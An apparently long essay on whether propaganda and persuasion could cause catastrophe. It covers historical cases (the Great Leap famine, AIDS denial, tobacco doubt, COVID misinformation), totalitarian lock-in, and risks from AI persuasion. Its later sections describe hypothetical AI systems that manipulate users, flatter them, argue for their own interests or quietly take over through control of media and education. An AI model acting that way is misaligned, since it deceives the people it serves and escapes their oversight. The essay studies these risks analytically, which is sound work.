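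Local officials competed to please Mao by reporting miraculous harvests, called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how the record claim for rice rose from 3,275 jin per mu in July 1958 to 60,437 in September, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, which is dozens of times a good modern yield. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated that year's grain output. Sichuan, the most populous, reported twice its real harvest, and Shandong reported four times its real harvest.

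The government acted on these figures. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Real harvests were also falling, but in 1959 the state collected 10% more grain from the countryside and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes.

Few people could safely correct the mistake. Mao had forced two senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, to confess to excessive caution, and cautious provincial leaders had lost their posts. The state controlled the newspapers, which reported record harvests. It had also closed the grain markets, so a shortage would not show up as rising prices. Local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside.

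Fan and colleagues tried to infer who knew about the famine from who acted on it. Provincial officials could return some of the collected grain to villages, and by 1959 they were returning more where the famine was worse. The central government decided how much grain to move between provinces, and it did not favour the worst-hit ones until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine but the central government largely did not. Once national relief began, deaths fell from over ten million in 1960 to about two million in 1961, even though the countryside had less food left per person than in either of the previous two years.

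Meng and colleagues offer an explanation in which nobody has to lie. They calculate that after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass starvation. But the food was in the wrong places, and death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person, which did not happen in other years.

Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the state set each region's grain quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners expect a rich region to grow 400 kg of grain per person and a poor region to grow 250 kg. They want to leave 200 kg per person in each, so they set quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 320 kg and 200 kg, the rich region keeps 120 kg and the poor region keeps 150 kg, so the famine is worse in the region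 with better farmland. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths.

The pattern that Fan and colleagues found doesn't prove that Beijing was ignorant. Fixed quotas would also have kept grain flowing out of starving provinces, or leaders might have known the truth but cared more about feeding the cities. But neither explanation fits the decision to plant less grain, which makes sense only if the leaders believed they had too much. The false reports probably made the famine larger and longer, though nobody has shown by how much.

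Kung and Chen argued in 2011 that officials with more to gain from promotion took more grain, and Meng and colleagues report that this result explains about 16% of the deaths. That figure is no longer safe to use, because the *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials just above and just below the cut-off for full membership of the party's Central Committee, and still found that their status affected how much grain they took.

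Peasants starved because the state forced its leaders' mistake on them, not because propaganda had convinced them that they had enough to eat. The state banned private grain stores, sometimes ran brutal campaigns against hiding food, and stopped people from leaving. Those who ate green crops from the fields broke the law. A few men at the top held the crucial false belief, and the subordinates who fed it acted from fear and ambition as much as conviction. Propaganda contributed by making caution look like disloyalty and by filling the newspapers with invented harvests, and it may have been necessary for a famine on this scale.

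### A president's doubts about AIDS

South Africa's AIDS policy is a smaller case in which a few powerful people held the false belief. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, took up the arguments of a small group of dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS and called antiretroviral drugs poisonous. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, recommended garlic, lemon and beetroot. The manufacturer of a drug that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies had offered it free, but the government held it back until the country's highest court ordered its wider use in 2002. The cabinet did not approve a national treatment programme until 2003.

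In 2008 Chigwedere and co-authors estimated that South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people treated with the number the government could feasibly have treated. In 2005 about 23% of South Africans who needed the drugs were getting them, against 85% of those in need in Botswana and 71% in Namibia. They cautiously assumed that South Africa could have reached 50%. They put the loss at about 2.2 million years of life, or 6.7 years for each untreated patient, and estimated that the delay also led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV.

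The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared South Africa with its Western Cape province, which had defied national policy and provided antiretroviral drugs sooner. She estimated that the same approach nationwide would have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates agree, which makes them more credible, but both depend on how quickly poorer provinces could have expanded treatment.

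Both estimates count deaths caused by a policy. Most of those who died would have gone untreated whatever they believed about AIDS, because the clinics had no drugs to give them, and activists went to court to get treatment. The minister's advice may have led some patients to refuse medicine, but neither estimate counts them separately. The dissidents' influence on the president mattered far more than any influence they had on the public. The estimated death toll is about 3% of the ten-million threshold.

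### Tobacco companies and manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies set out to make the public doubt that smoking was dangerous. By the early 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. A 1969 internal memo at one company, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy: "Doubt is our product". Campaigns against action on climate change later used the same method. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and about nicotine.

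The World Health Organization puts the number of deaths from tobacco in the 20th century at about 100 million. Researchers usually calculate such figures from the attributable fraction, the share of deaths that would not have occurred if nobody had smoked:

F = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of the population that smokes, and R is the death rate of smokers divided by that of non-smokers. If 30% of people smoke and smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers, F is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. The formula attributes deaths to smoking but does not show how many smokers would have quit, or never started, if the companies had been honest.

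The companies' persuasion could plausibly have caused a tenth of the century's tobacco deaths, which would be ten million. In 2014 Holford and colleagues estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control saved about 8 million others from an early death. Since honest information and government action evidently prevented millions of deaths, several decades of organised doubt may have added millions. But part of the 8 million is due to taxes and smoking bans, which work without changing anyone's beliefs, and the estimate covers only one country.

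Addiction also makes it difficult to attribute smoking deaths to false belief, because many smokers know that cigarettes are killing them and still cannot stop. But nicotine makes persuasion more effective, since an advertisement that persuades a 15-year-old to smoke for a few months may create a lifelong smoker. Some deaths that seem to be caused by addiction therefore began with persuasion. However, smoking was already common before the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on its dangers, and many of the people it killed had started when few knew of the danger.

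### COVID-19 on television and Facebook

Early in the pandemic, Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity hosted two of the most popular programmes on the American channel Fox News. Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Hannity played it down until mid-March. Bursztyn, Rao, Roth and Yanagizawa-Drott (who had also studied radio in Rwanda) compared counties where Carlson's programme was more popular with counties where Hannity's was.

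Hannity's viewers might have been less careful anyway. To account for this, the researchers used regional differences in when people usually watch television, since the programmes aired an hour apart. Where Hannity's relative audience was one standard deviation larger, there were roughly 30% more cases in mid-March and 20% more deaths at the end of the month. The country had recorded only a few thousand deaths by then, and the gap narrowed after Hannity changed his tone. The study shows that false reassurance can kill, but it covers only a few weeks of a pandemic that lasted years.

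Persuasion about vaccines had more time to do harm. In 2024 Allen, Watts and Rand published a study of 13,206 links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They ran experiments with more than 18,000 people to measure how reading such material changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then trained a model to predict each link's effect, and multiplied that by the number of people who had seen the link.

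Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, but few people saw them. The flagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged ones lowered it by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much. One of the most viewed unflagged stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection. The report was accurate, but it could make readers fear a very rare event. Much of this damage did not come from propaganda, since a newspaper can report a death without campaigning against vaccines.

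Allen, Watts and Rand suggest that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content on Facebook. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated that fuller vaccination could have prevented about 319,000 American deaths between January 2021 and April 2022, when about 60 million adults were still not fully vaccinated. If the 3 million were typical of those 60 million, the content would account for a twentieth of those preventable deaths, or about 16,000. The true figure could be well above or below this very rough estimate, because some people who hesitated in early 2021 were vaccinated later, and Facebook was only one source of doubt.

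### The cases against the thresholds

The Great Leap famine in China, smoking and the COVID-19 pandemic each killed more than ten million people. The virus was clearly the main cause of the pandemic deaths, and the estimated effects of misinformation are either hundreds of times smaller than the ten-million threshold or cover only a short period. False belief contributed to the famine, but the famine also depended on forced grain collection. Smoking is the strongest candidate for ten million deaths caused mainly by persuasion, but nobody has separated tobacco companies' influence from addiction and habit well enough to prove it. The deaths from smoking also built up over a century, so it is a stretch to call them a single catastrophe.

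None of the five comes near the death of a tenth of humanity, and none permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

| Case | Estimated deaths | Above ten million? | Was persuasion the main cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | About 40,000 | No | Probably, with cattle disease and colonial pressure behind it |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | 16.5–45 million | Yes | Not shown; leaders' false beliefs did their harm through coercion |
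| South African AIDS denial, 2000–05 | More than 330,000 | No | No; the government withheld treatment |
| Tobacco, 20th century | About 100 million from smoking; the campaigns' share is unknown | Yes for smoking, possibly for the campaigns | Possibly, together with addiction |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | About 15 million worldwide; perhaps 16,000 in the United States from vaccine-sceptical Facebook content | Yes for the pandemic, no for the measured effect of persuasion | No |

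## How propaganda could make a tyranny or an ideology permanent

A famine ends, and the survivors can rebuild. An oppressive government or a harmful ideology that nobody could ever remove would go on doing damage for as long as humanity lasted, so it could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed fewer people than the Great Leap famine. This is the most plausible way for mass persuasion to destroy humanity's potential without a war. The argument has four premises:

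1. A movement uses persuasion to win power, or to keep power that it won some other way.
2. It controls what people can read, hear and say, so that no rival can build a following.
3. It teaches each new generation the same beliefs and loses little in the copying.
4. The events that ended or softened earlier regimes of this kind stop happening.

If all four hold, the result is lock-in, a state that is practically impossible to reverse. Evidence from German radio gives some support to the idea that persuasion helps to win power, although Hitler was already chancellor when the Nazis took over the broadcasts.

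Showing that nothing would ever end such a regime is much harder, because the regime only has to fall once. If its chance of falling is h each year, the probability that it lasts T years is (1 − h)^T. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Propaganda that halved the yearly risk would raise this to about one in 150, and an even chance would require a yearly risk below 0.07%. Real regimes do not face a constant risk, and one that had survived several changes of leader might be much safer afterwards. Even so, propaganda that makes a government somewhat more secure falls far short of making it permanent.

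### Why earlier tyrannies ended

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life, including what people think. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. In extracts on the economics blog Econlib (2005), he observes that the main examples did not last long, and asks whether this was inherent or an accident. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was defeated in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

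In the Soviet Union and China, the change began inside the leadership after Stalin and Mao had died. Caplan therefore thinks that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. It needs new leaders who share the old ones' beliefs, and it could try to produce them by isolating them from the rest of the world. But while freer countries exist, a regime that learns nothing from them falls dangerously behind, and leaders who do learn from them may lose their faith. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government. A world government would have no foreign rivals to keep up with, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

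Deng and his colleagues had lived with the party's propaganda for decades and had helped to run it, yet they changed course, which counts against the view that propaganda could make a tyranny or an ideology permanent. North Korea supports that view better. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice, in a country where most people have very little access to foreign news. It has fallen far behind South Korea, as Caplan's dilemma predicts, but it has not collapsed. Its rulers also rely on prison camps and a guarded border, so we can't tell from this case how much of their success is due to persuasion.

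Caplan gave a 5% probability, explicitly as a guess, that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more (quoted in Econlib (2008)). This covers regimes that rule by any means, including pure force, so the probability of one that depends on propaganda must be lower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, separates the question of whether a regime could rise to dominance from whether it could then entrench itself. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum version of the profile, adds a gradual drift in values to the usual threats to a regime, foreign enemies and internal resistance. Mass indoctrination is most relevant to that drift, because it aims to make children believe what their parents believed.

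### How long indoctrination lasts

The Nazis put unusual effort into teaching children to hate. They worked race into the whole school curriculum, made the Hitler Youth compulsory, and devoted 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about whether Jews have too much influence, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

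People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The youngest of them were only six when the war ended. Women born in the 1920s were also more likely to hold these views, but men born then were not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest this is because many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties.

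Indoctrination had a larger effect where antisemitism was already stronger, as measured by votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. This resembles what Adena and colleagues found for radio and the medieval massacres. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head made no measurable difference to this generation. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the effect to schools and youth organisations. They infer this by elimination, because these institutions reached children throughout Germany and left no unexposed region for comparison. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which may have affected their views.

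Twelve years of Nazi rule thus still affected Germans' beliefs half a century after the regime ended. But roughly nine in ten people in the most affected generation were not committed antisemites by this measure, and Germans born later were less antisemitic on average. Some of the prejudice did pass down, as antisemitism was also higher among people born after 1975 in towns where indoctrination had been most effective. These results show how fast indoctrinated beliefs fade when the state stops teaching them, but a regime that stayed in power would keep teaching them.

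China provides evidence from a government still in power. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new high-school politics textbooks, partly to give students what the education ministry called "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and each began with a single entering class, so students one year apart could study from different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students to measure the effect of the new textbooks.

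The researchers compared how students' views changed from one class to the next in provinces that switched to the new books and in provinces that did not. Suppose trust in officials rises from 40% to 50% between two classes in a province with new books, and from 40% to 43% between the same two classes in a province that kept the old ones. The extra 7 points are the estimated effect of the books. This comparison removes the influence of lasting differences between provinces and of changes that affected students everywhere.

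Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic but were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets, as the government intended. An earlier version of the study by Cantoni and colleagues (2014) estimated that the textbooks persuaded around 20% of the students who would not otherwise have agreed with the government. If half of students would have agreed anyway, this would raise agreement to 60%.

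Other parts of the programme failed. Students did not develop a significantly broader sense of national identity that included ethnic minorities, and their support for environmental protection moved away from the programme's goal. They made fewer risky investments, which fits their new doubts about markets, but their political activity did not change significantly. Students knew that the party influenced their textbooks and could look up different views online, so ignorance of other opinions does not fully explain their attitudes. The survey covered students at one elite university within a few years of leaving school, so it cannot show whether the new beliefs would last into middle age, let alone pass to their children.

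### Censorship that people could evade

A textbook is easier to believe if its readers never look for anything that contradicts it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how much China's internet censorship depends on people's lack of interest in what it blocks. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random subset 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the censorship. For four months, they encouraged some of these students to visit blocked Western news sites.

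Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. The students who received encouragement kept reading foreign news after the incentives stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They learned about events that Chinese media had censored, became less satisfied with the government and were more likely to want changes in the country's institutions. Chen and Yang's 2018 draft combined all the measures into one ranking, on which the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

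The students did not become more likely to protest, but more of them planned to leave. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the research, reports that they were 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. Information spread slowly. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

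Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model of the student population. Giving free access to many more students would barely threaten the censorship, because few would use it to read the news and those few would tell too few others. Giving every student the encouragement as well would spread the information to almost everyone. A government can therefore control what people know even if its censorship can be bypassed, provided that people don't expect to find anything worthwhile by bypassing it.

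Many students changed their minds within 18 months, after a whole childhood of official schooling and news. Their earlier views seem to have depended on continuing control. A permanent regime would have to keep people uninterested in other sources of information for centuries, including through disasters that gave them good reasons to look elsewhere.

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats rely on this kind of manipulation more than on terror. In their theory, the public wants a competent ruler but cannot observe competence directly, while a better-informed minority can. The ruler buys off or silences that minority, floods the media with good news and holds elections he expects to win. He hides repression because open violence would suggest that he is failing. In a 2022 book, they classify about one in eight of the autocrats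 who took power in the 1970s as ruling mainly this way, compared with about half of those who took power in the 2000s.

Their work shows that persuasion can keep a ruler in power without mass killing, but it gives little reason to expect that ruler to last forever. Such manipulation depends on the ruler's popularity, and a long economic slump is hard to hide from people who have lost their jobs. Some of these rulers have gone back to harsher methods when their popularity was in danger. Vladimir Putin's government, for example, has imprisoned people for criticising its war in Ukraine.

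### Pretended belief, divided elites and force

People under a dictatorship have good reasons to lie about what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. He argued that citizens had hidden their opposition and that each had waited to see whether others would protest first.

Suppose 100 people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, another will join when one person is protesting, another when two are, and so on. The first protester then sets off a chain that brings out all 100. But if the person who would have joined after one protester waits for two instead, the protest stops at one. The groups in these two cases are almost equally ready to revolt, and the secret police could hardly tell them apart.

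A regime whose subjects only pretend to believe may be much weaker than it looks. But pretence can become belief over generations, because children hear what adults say in public and may never learn what they think in private. A former member of the Hitler Youth, quoted by Voigtländer and Voth, thought that children like him had a chance only if their parents dared to pass on their opposition, and that few parents did. Pretence is therefore a bigger obstacle to permanence in a regime's first decades than it would be after a century, when nobody alive would remember anything else.

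Elites are harder to deceive than the public, and deceiving them is dangerous for a regime. China's leaders cut grain planting in 1959 because they believed their own officials' false reports. To avoid such mistakes, a government has to let some people know the truth, and those people are also the best placed to remove the leader or change the policy. Propaganda aimed at the public does not remove this threat, and propaganda that also fooled the elite would make the government worse at surviving droughts, epidemics and new technology. A world government could perhaps survive more mistakes because no rival would take advantage of them.

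Force may also matter more than persuasion in keeping a regime in power. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours, and did not need those people's agreement. The main-cause reading requires comparing the actual regime with one that had the same police, prisons and weapons but no propaganda. If the regime without propaganda would last just as long, the outcome is Ord's enforced dystopia and persuasion is not its main cause. The outcome is a desired dystopia, and persuasion probably is the main cause, if the population would defend the system even without the police. All the large totalitarian states used force and propaganda at the same time, so there is no clean historical comparison.

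Force depends partly on persuasion, because soldiers and guards have to obey. But they are a small part of the population, and pay, privileges and fear can also keep them loyal. If machines could watch and punish people without human guards, a tyranny would be more likely to last, but propaganda would matter less.

A persuasive adviser or AI system might also convince a few generals or ministers to hand over power. That could start the same tyranny, but it would not be mass persuasion, because it would rely on the authority those people held rather than on what the public believed.

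### More faithful copies of an ideology

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes argues that AI could remove some of the obstacles to keeping an ideology unchanged. Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that tell followers to recruit others and raise their children as believers tend to grow. But parents and teachers pass on ideas imperfectly, and which ideas succeed depends partly on chance and partly on truth, since a belief that keeps failing in practice is harder to hold.

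Small differences in how faithfully each generation copies a creed become large over many generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of believers' children in each generation keep the creed unchanged and nobody joins from outside. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, 13% of the original believers' descendants still hold it (0.95^40). If 99% of each generation keeps it, 67% still do.

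Human persuaders are limited most by how little personal attention they can give. Barnes thinks that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than short messages do, but no party or church can give every citizen a devoted friend. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could talk to someone every day, and might influence their opinions the way a charismatic, opinionated spouse does. Its influence could last even if no conversation changed their mind for good, as long as it became the source they trusted most and kept bringing them back before the effect wore off.

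Such tools could help any ideology, true or false, keep more of its followers. Barnes expects this to strengthen selection for ideologies that spread aggressively. People would also have a new reason to shut out other opinions, since they might fear that someone else's AI would manipulate them or their children. At the extreme, the world could divide into isolated ideological groups that could not cooperate, or a government could use the same tools to stabilise its own rule. Even without a tyrant, the isolated groups could lose much of humanity's potential if none of them could ever recognise a moral mistake.

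Barnes estimated the chances that three kinds of persuasive AI would become possible at least a year before AI systems could make long-term strategic plans, after which she thought their other powers would matter more. She gave 30% each to a moderately persuasive companion and a moderately persuasive assistant, and 15% to "highly competent persuasion". This last meant that a person who knew the AI might lie and show fake videos would still have about an even chance of coming to trust it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes called the odds "very made-up numbers". She also gave reasons for doubt, including that evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

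Overall, Barnes judged the threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Someone who gave alignment failure a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would then give persuasion about 1%. The two dangers overlap, though, and she thought about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion. She was also unsure whether persuasion was best seen as a separate threat.

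Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, had written an essay on AI persuasion tools the year before. He replied that Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities. His own scenario involved two changes by 2026, and no charming AI companions. First, AI would make censorship about a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor could do work that had needed hundreds or thousands. Second, it would double the effect of propaganda. Kokotajlo supposed that an hour a week of partisan content moved someone 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020, and would move them 4 points with AI. He compared populations to territory that ideologies fight over, and thought that ideologies with the new tools would win people from the others and become more dogmatic and more stable.

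Both numbers were illustrations, and Kokotajlo asked for research on how the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda had changed over time. His scenario fits the Chinese evidence better than Barnes's more dramatic one. The new textbooks changed the views of about a fifth of the students who would not otherwise have agreed with the government. In Chen and Yang's separate experiment, few students sought out censored information even when they had free tools to reach it. Cheaper and slightly better versions of these methods could therefore matter, but mainly by helping a regime silence rivals and teach children. They would not give an ageing dictator a reliable successor or stop the elite from quarrelling. Kokotajlo described these milder possibilities as significant existential risk factors, which is a weaker claim than calling them catastrophes in their own right.

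The order in which people adopt persuasive AI and truthful assistants could matter more than how strong either eventually becomes. Barnes suggests that once highly persuasive systems are widespread, the people who control them could take over any effort to certify which AI is truthful. If people already rely on truthful assistants by then, those assistants could filter out the manipulation.

### Values that change without a takeover

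An ideology could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Companies often train AI systems on customers' reactions, which rewards answers that people like. Barnes warns that such training tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. If people then learned about most questions from AI, their opinions would shape the next round of training, and mistakes could pass back and forth between people and AI for generations. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and each one might be doing what its users wanted.

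A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* imagines a more directed version, in which AI makes most of the media, produces most of the knowledge and in effect raises children. A superintelligent system in that position could take over so subtly that people noticed only when it was too late. Kokotajlo thought that chatbots might start to argue for their own interests without any company telling them to. He asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for its opinion on an imaginary bill to limit persuasive chatbots. In five attempts, it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. Such a small test of an old model is weak evidence about today's systems, but it illustrates how an AI system's opinion on a political question could depend on chance or on details of its training.

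Beliefs about moral and philosophical questions are the most vulnerable to this kind of drift. A patient whose AI gives bad medical advice may get worse and stop trusting it, but nobody gets a similar warning after accepting a bad argument about what makes life worth living. Another commenter points out that developers can easily ask people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, while there is little agreement on what would make it correct. Even careful training for truthfulness might not help. If engineers in the 1890s had built an assistant that faithfully repeated respectable opinion, it might have taught scientific racism to every child who asked.

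Human values have always changed, and most people today are glad that they did not inherit all the values of the 1890s. A change caused by AI would be a loss if the new values were much worse and people could no longer find that out, for instance because every source they consulted had learned from the same feedback, but AI's involvement alone would not make it a loss. That outcome seems less likely while people use competing systems, read old books and argue with neighbours who disagree with them. People would also have more time to notice a mistake during a slow change than during a coup, although their own judgement would be changing as well.

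## How damaged public judgement lets other disasters happen

Persuasion could also make a disaster worse without starting it. The damage from a new virus or a warming climate depends on whether people recognise the danger and agree on a response in time. If propaganda has left them unable to do so, it has acted as what Ord calls a risk factor.

### Agreeing on a danger in time

Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies*, studied it by running workshops on invented crises. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that led the project, lists six of these crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.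 For each crisis, the researchers mapped who might interfere with the response, who would try to contain the damage and where the flow of information could break down.

Their main concern is collective action. People are less likely to act together if they disagree about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response would work. Suppose a city can stop an epidemic only if 80% of residents stay at home for three weeks. A campaign that convinces a quarter of residents that the disease is a hoax would make the plan fail, even though three-quarters still believe the health authorities. Some of the people who believe them may also go out, because they expect the plan to fail.

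Poor public judgement does more harm than mass persuasion alone, because a society could judge badly without anyone running a campaign. Seger and her co-authors worry about "blunderers" who spread falsehoods by mistake as well as adversaries who do it on purpose. People also have so much to read that they may miss important warnings, and news outlets compete for attention at the expense of accuracy. Closed communities reject whatever challenges their views, and technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

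In *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), Seger adds that a disinformation campaign could distract leaders from a developing threat, or cause a panic when there is no threat. In 2017, an argument between two men on a platform at London's Oxford Circus station caused alarm, and false Twitter reports of gunshots helped turn it into a stampede. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how false WhatsApp rumours in 2019 led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. After an attack in Southport in 2024, official information came slowly, and invented stories about the attacker's identity fuelled riots across the country.

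These cases were all small, so 30 experts met in September 2025 to explore a larger one, working through four more invented crises. In one, hostile states spend a long time spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Thieves then steal small sums from real accounts, which looks like proof of a cover-up. The banks' systems fail because so many customers try to move their money. When the government rescues one bank, people take it as confirmation that the whole system is collapsing. The scenario shows how a financial crash could happen, but not how likely it is.

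Seger also points out that in one respect the world's knowledge is more secure than ever. Science has produced vaccines and a plausible way to deflect an asteroid, and a good warning can now reach almost everyone quickly. A fair estimate of the damage from propaganda would therefore compare today's society with the same society without the propaganda, not with an imagined past in which everyone was well informed.

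### A modest decline in collective reasoning

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) applied a similar argument to AI. He expected persuasion technology to improve gradually and people's defences to improve too, leading to "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". The tools he had in mind included software that tests which messages work on which groups, algorithms that choose people's news, chatbots with millions of users that could be retrained to promote an ideology, and "coaches" that would advise a human persuader on what to say next. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, which fits the later finding that accurate but misleading stories on Facebook did more to discourage vaccination than flagged falsehoods.

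Kokotajlo argued that even small improvements in persuasion tools matter. If people passed a message on 10% more often, and that advantage held through 20 rounds of sharing, the message would end up with almost seven times as many copies (1.1^20). He expected people to use these tools on themselves and their allies, to become more faithful to their existing beliefs. He also predicted that there would be fewer ideologies. A reader doubted this and thought that each ideology might instead become harder to leave, so that fewer sources would be trusted by more than one side. Kokotajlo agreed that he might have emphasised the wrong thing.

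His main worry was that society would then be slower to notice and solve other problems, including the dangers of AI itself. The last date on which people can still act to prevent a disaster may be years before it happens. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040. A society that needs five years to agree on a response has to start by 2035, while one that needs ten has to start by 2030. Poor judgement therefore leaves less time to start, even if the technology arrives no sooner.

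Kokotajlo gave a 5% probability that this problem was more important than AI alignment. He labelled his essay speculation, and his evidence that collective reasoning had already declined was mostly his own impression of the previous decade. One reader questioned whether better persuasion was bad at all. Education also makes people better at arguing, and few people consider it a threat, so the danger may depend on whether persuasion improves faster than the other skills people use to shape the future.

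### Many small harms at once

Other writers think this kind of damage could end in an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" route, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance and unemployment have also reduced trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash and riots spread. People who distrust each other and their governments obstruct the repairs.

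Manipulation makes recovery harder in this story, but the cyberattack causes the blackouts. The story also ends with regional conflicts growing into larger wars, so it is not an example of a catastrophe without war. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

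Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims. AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make each other much worse, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He supports the second claim by arguing that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Disinformation does this by leaving people ignorant, distrustful and unable to agree. But Bales also names three causes that do not depend on persuasion: unrest caused by inequality, institutions exhausted by constant emergencies, and rich people who can protect themselves and so have little reason to help.

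Bales describes three disasters that damaged public judgement could allow: a few people or states gain extreme power, humans gradually hand over control to AI systems, or AI seizes power from a society too weak to stop it. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, and he notes that disinformation has plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

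*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence without a coup, because economies, governments and culture would no longer need their work. Harmful ideologies have always depended on human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology. Societies also need time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" against manipulation, as they did against spam email, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

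This outcome could happen without a war. In their argument, the main cause is that machines replace human labour and decision-making. Persuasion plays a smaller part, because influence over public opinion makes it harder for people to join together and stop the process. Even a population that reasoned well might fail to stop it, since any company or country that refused to use AI could lose out to those that used it.

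### Too stubborn to believe a true warning

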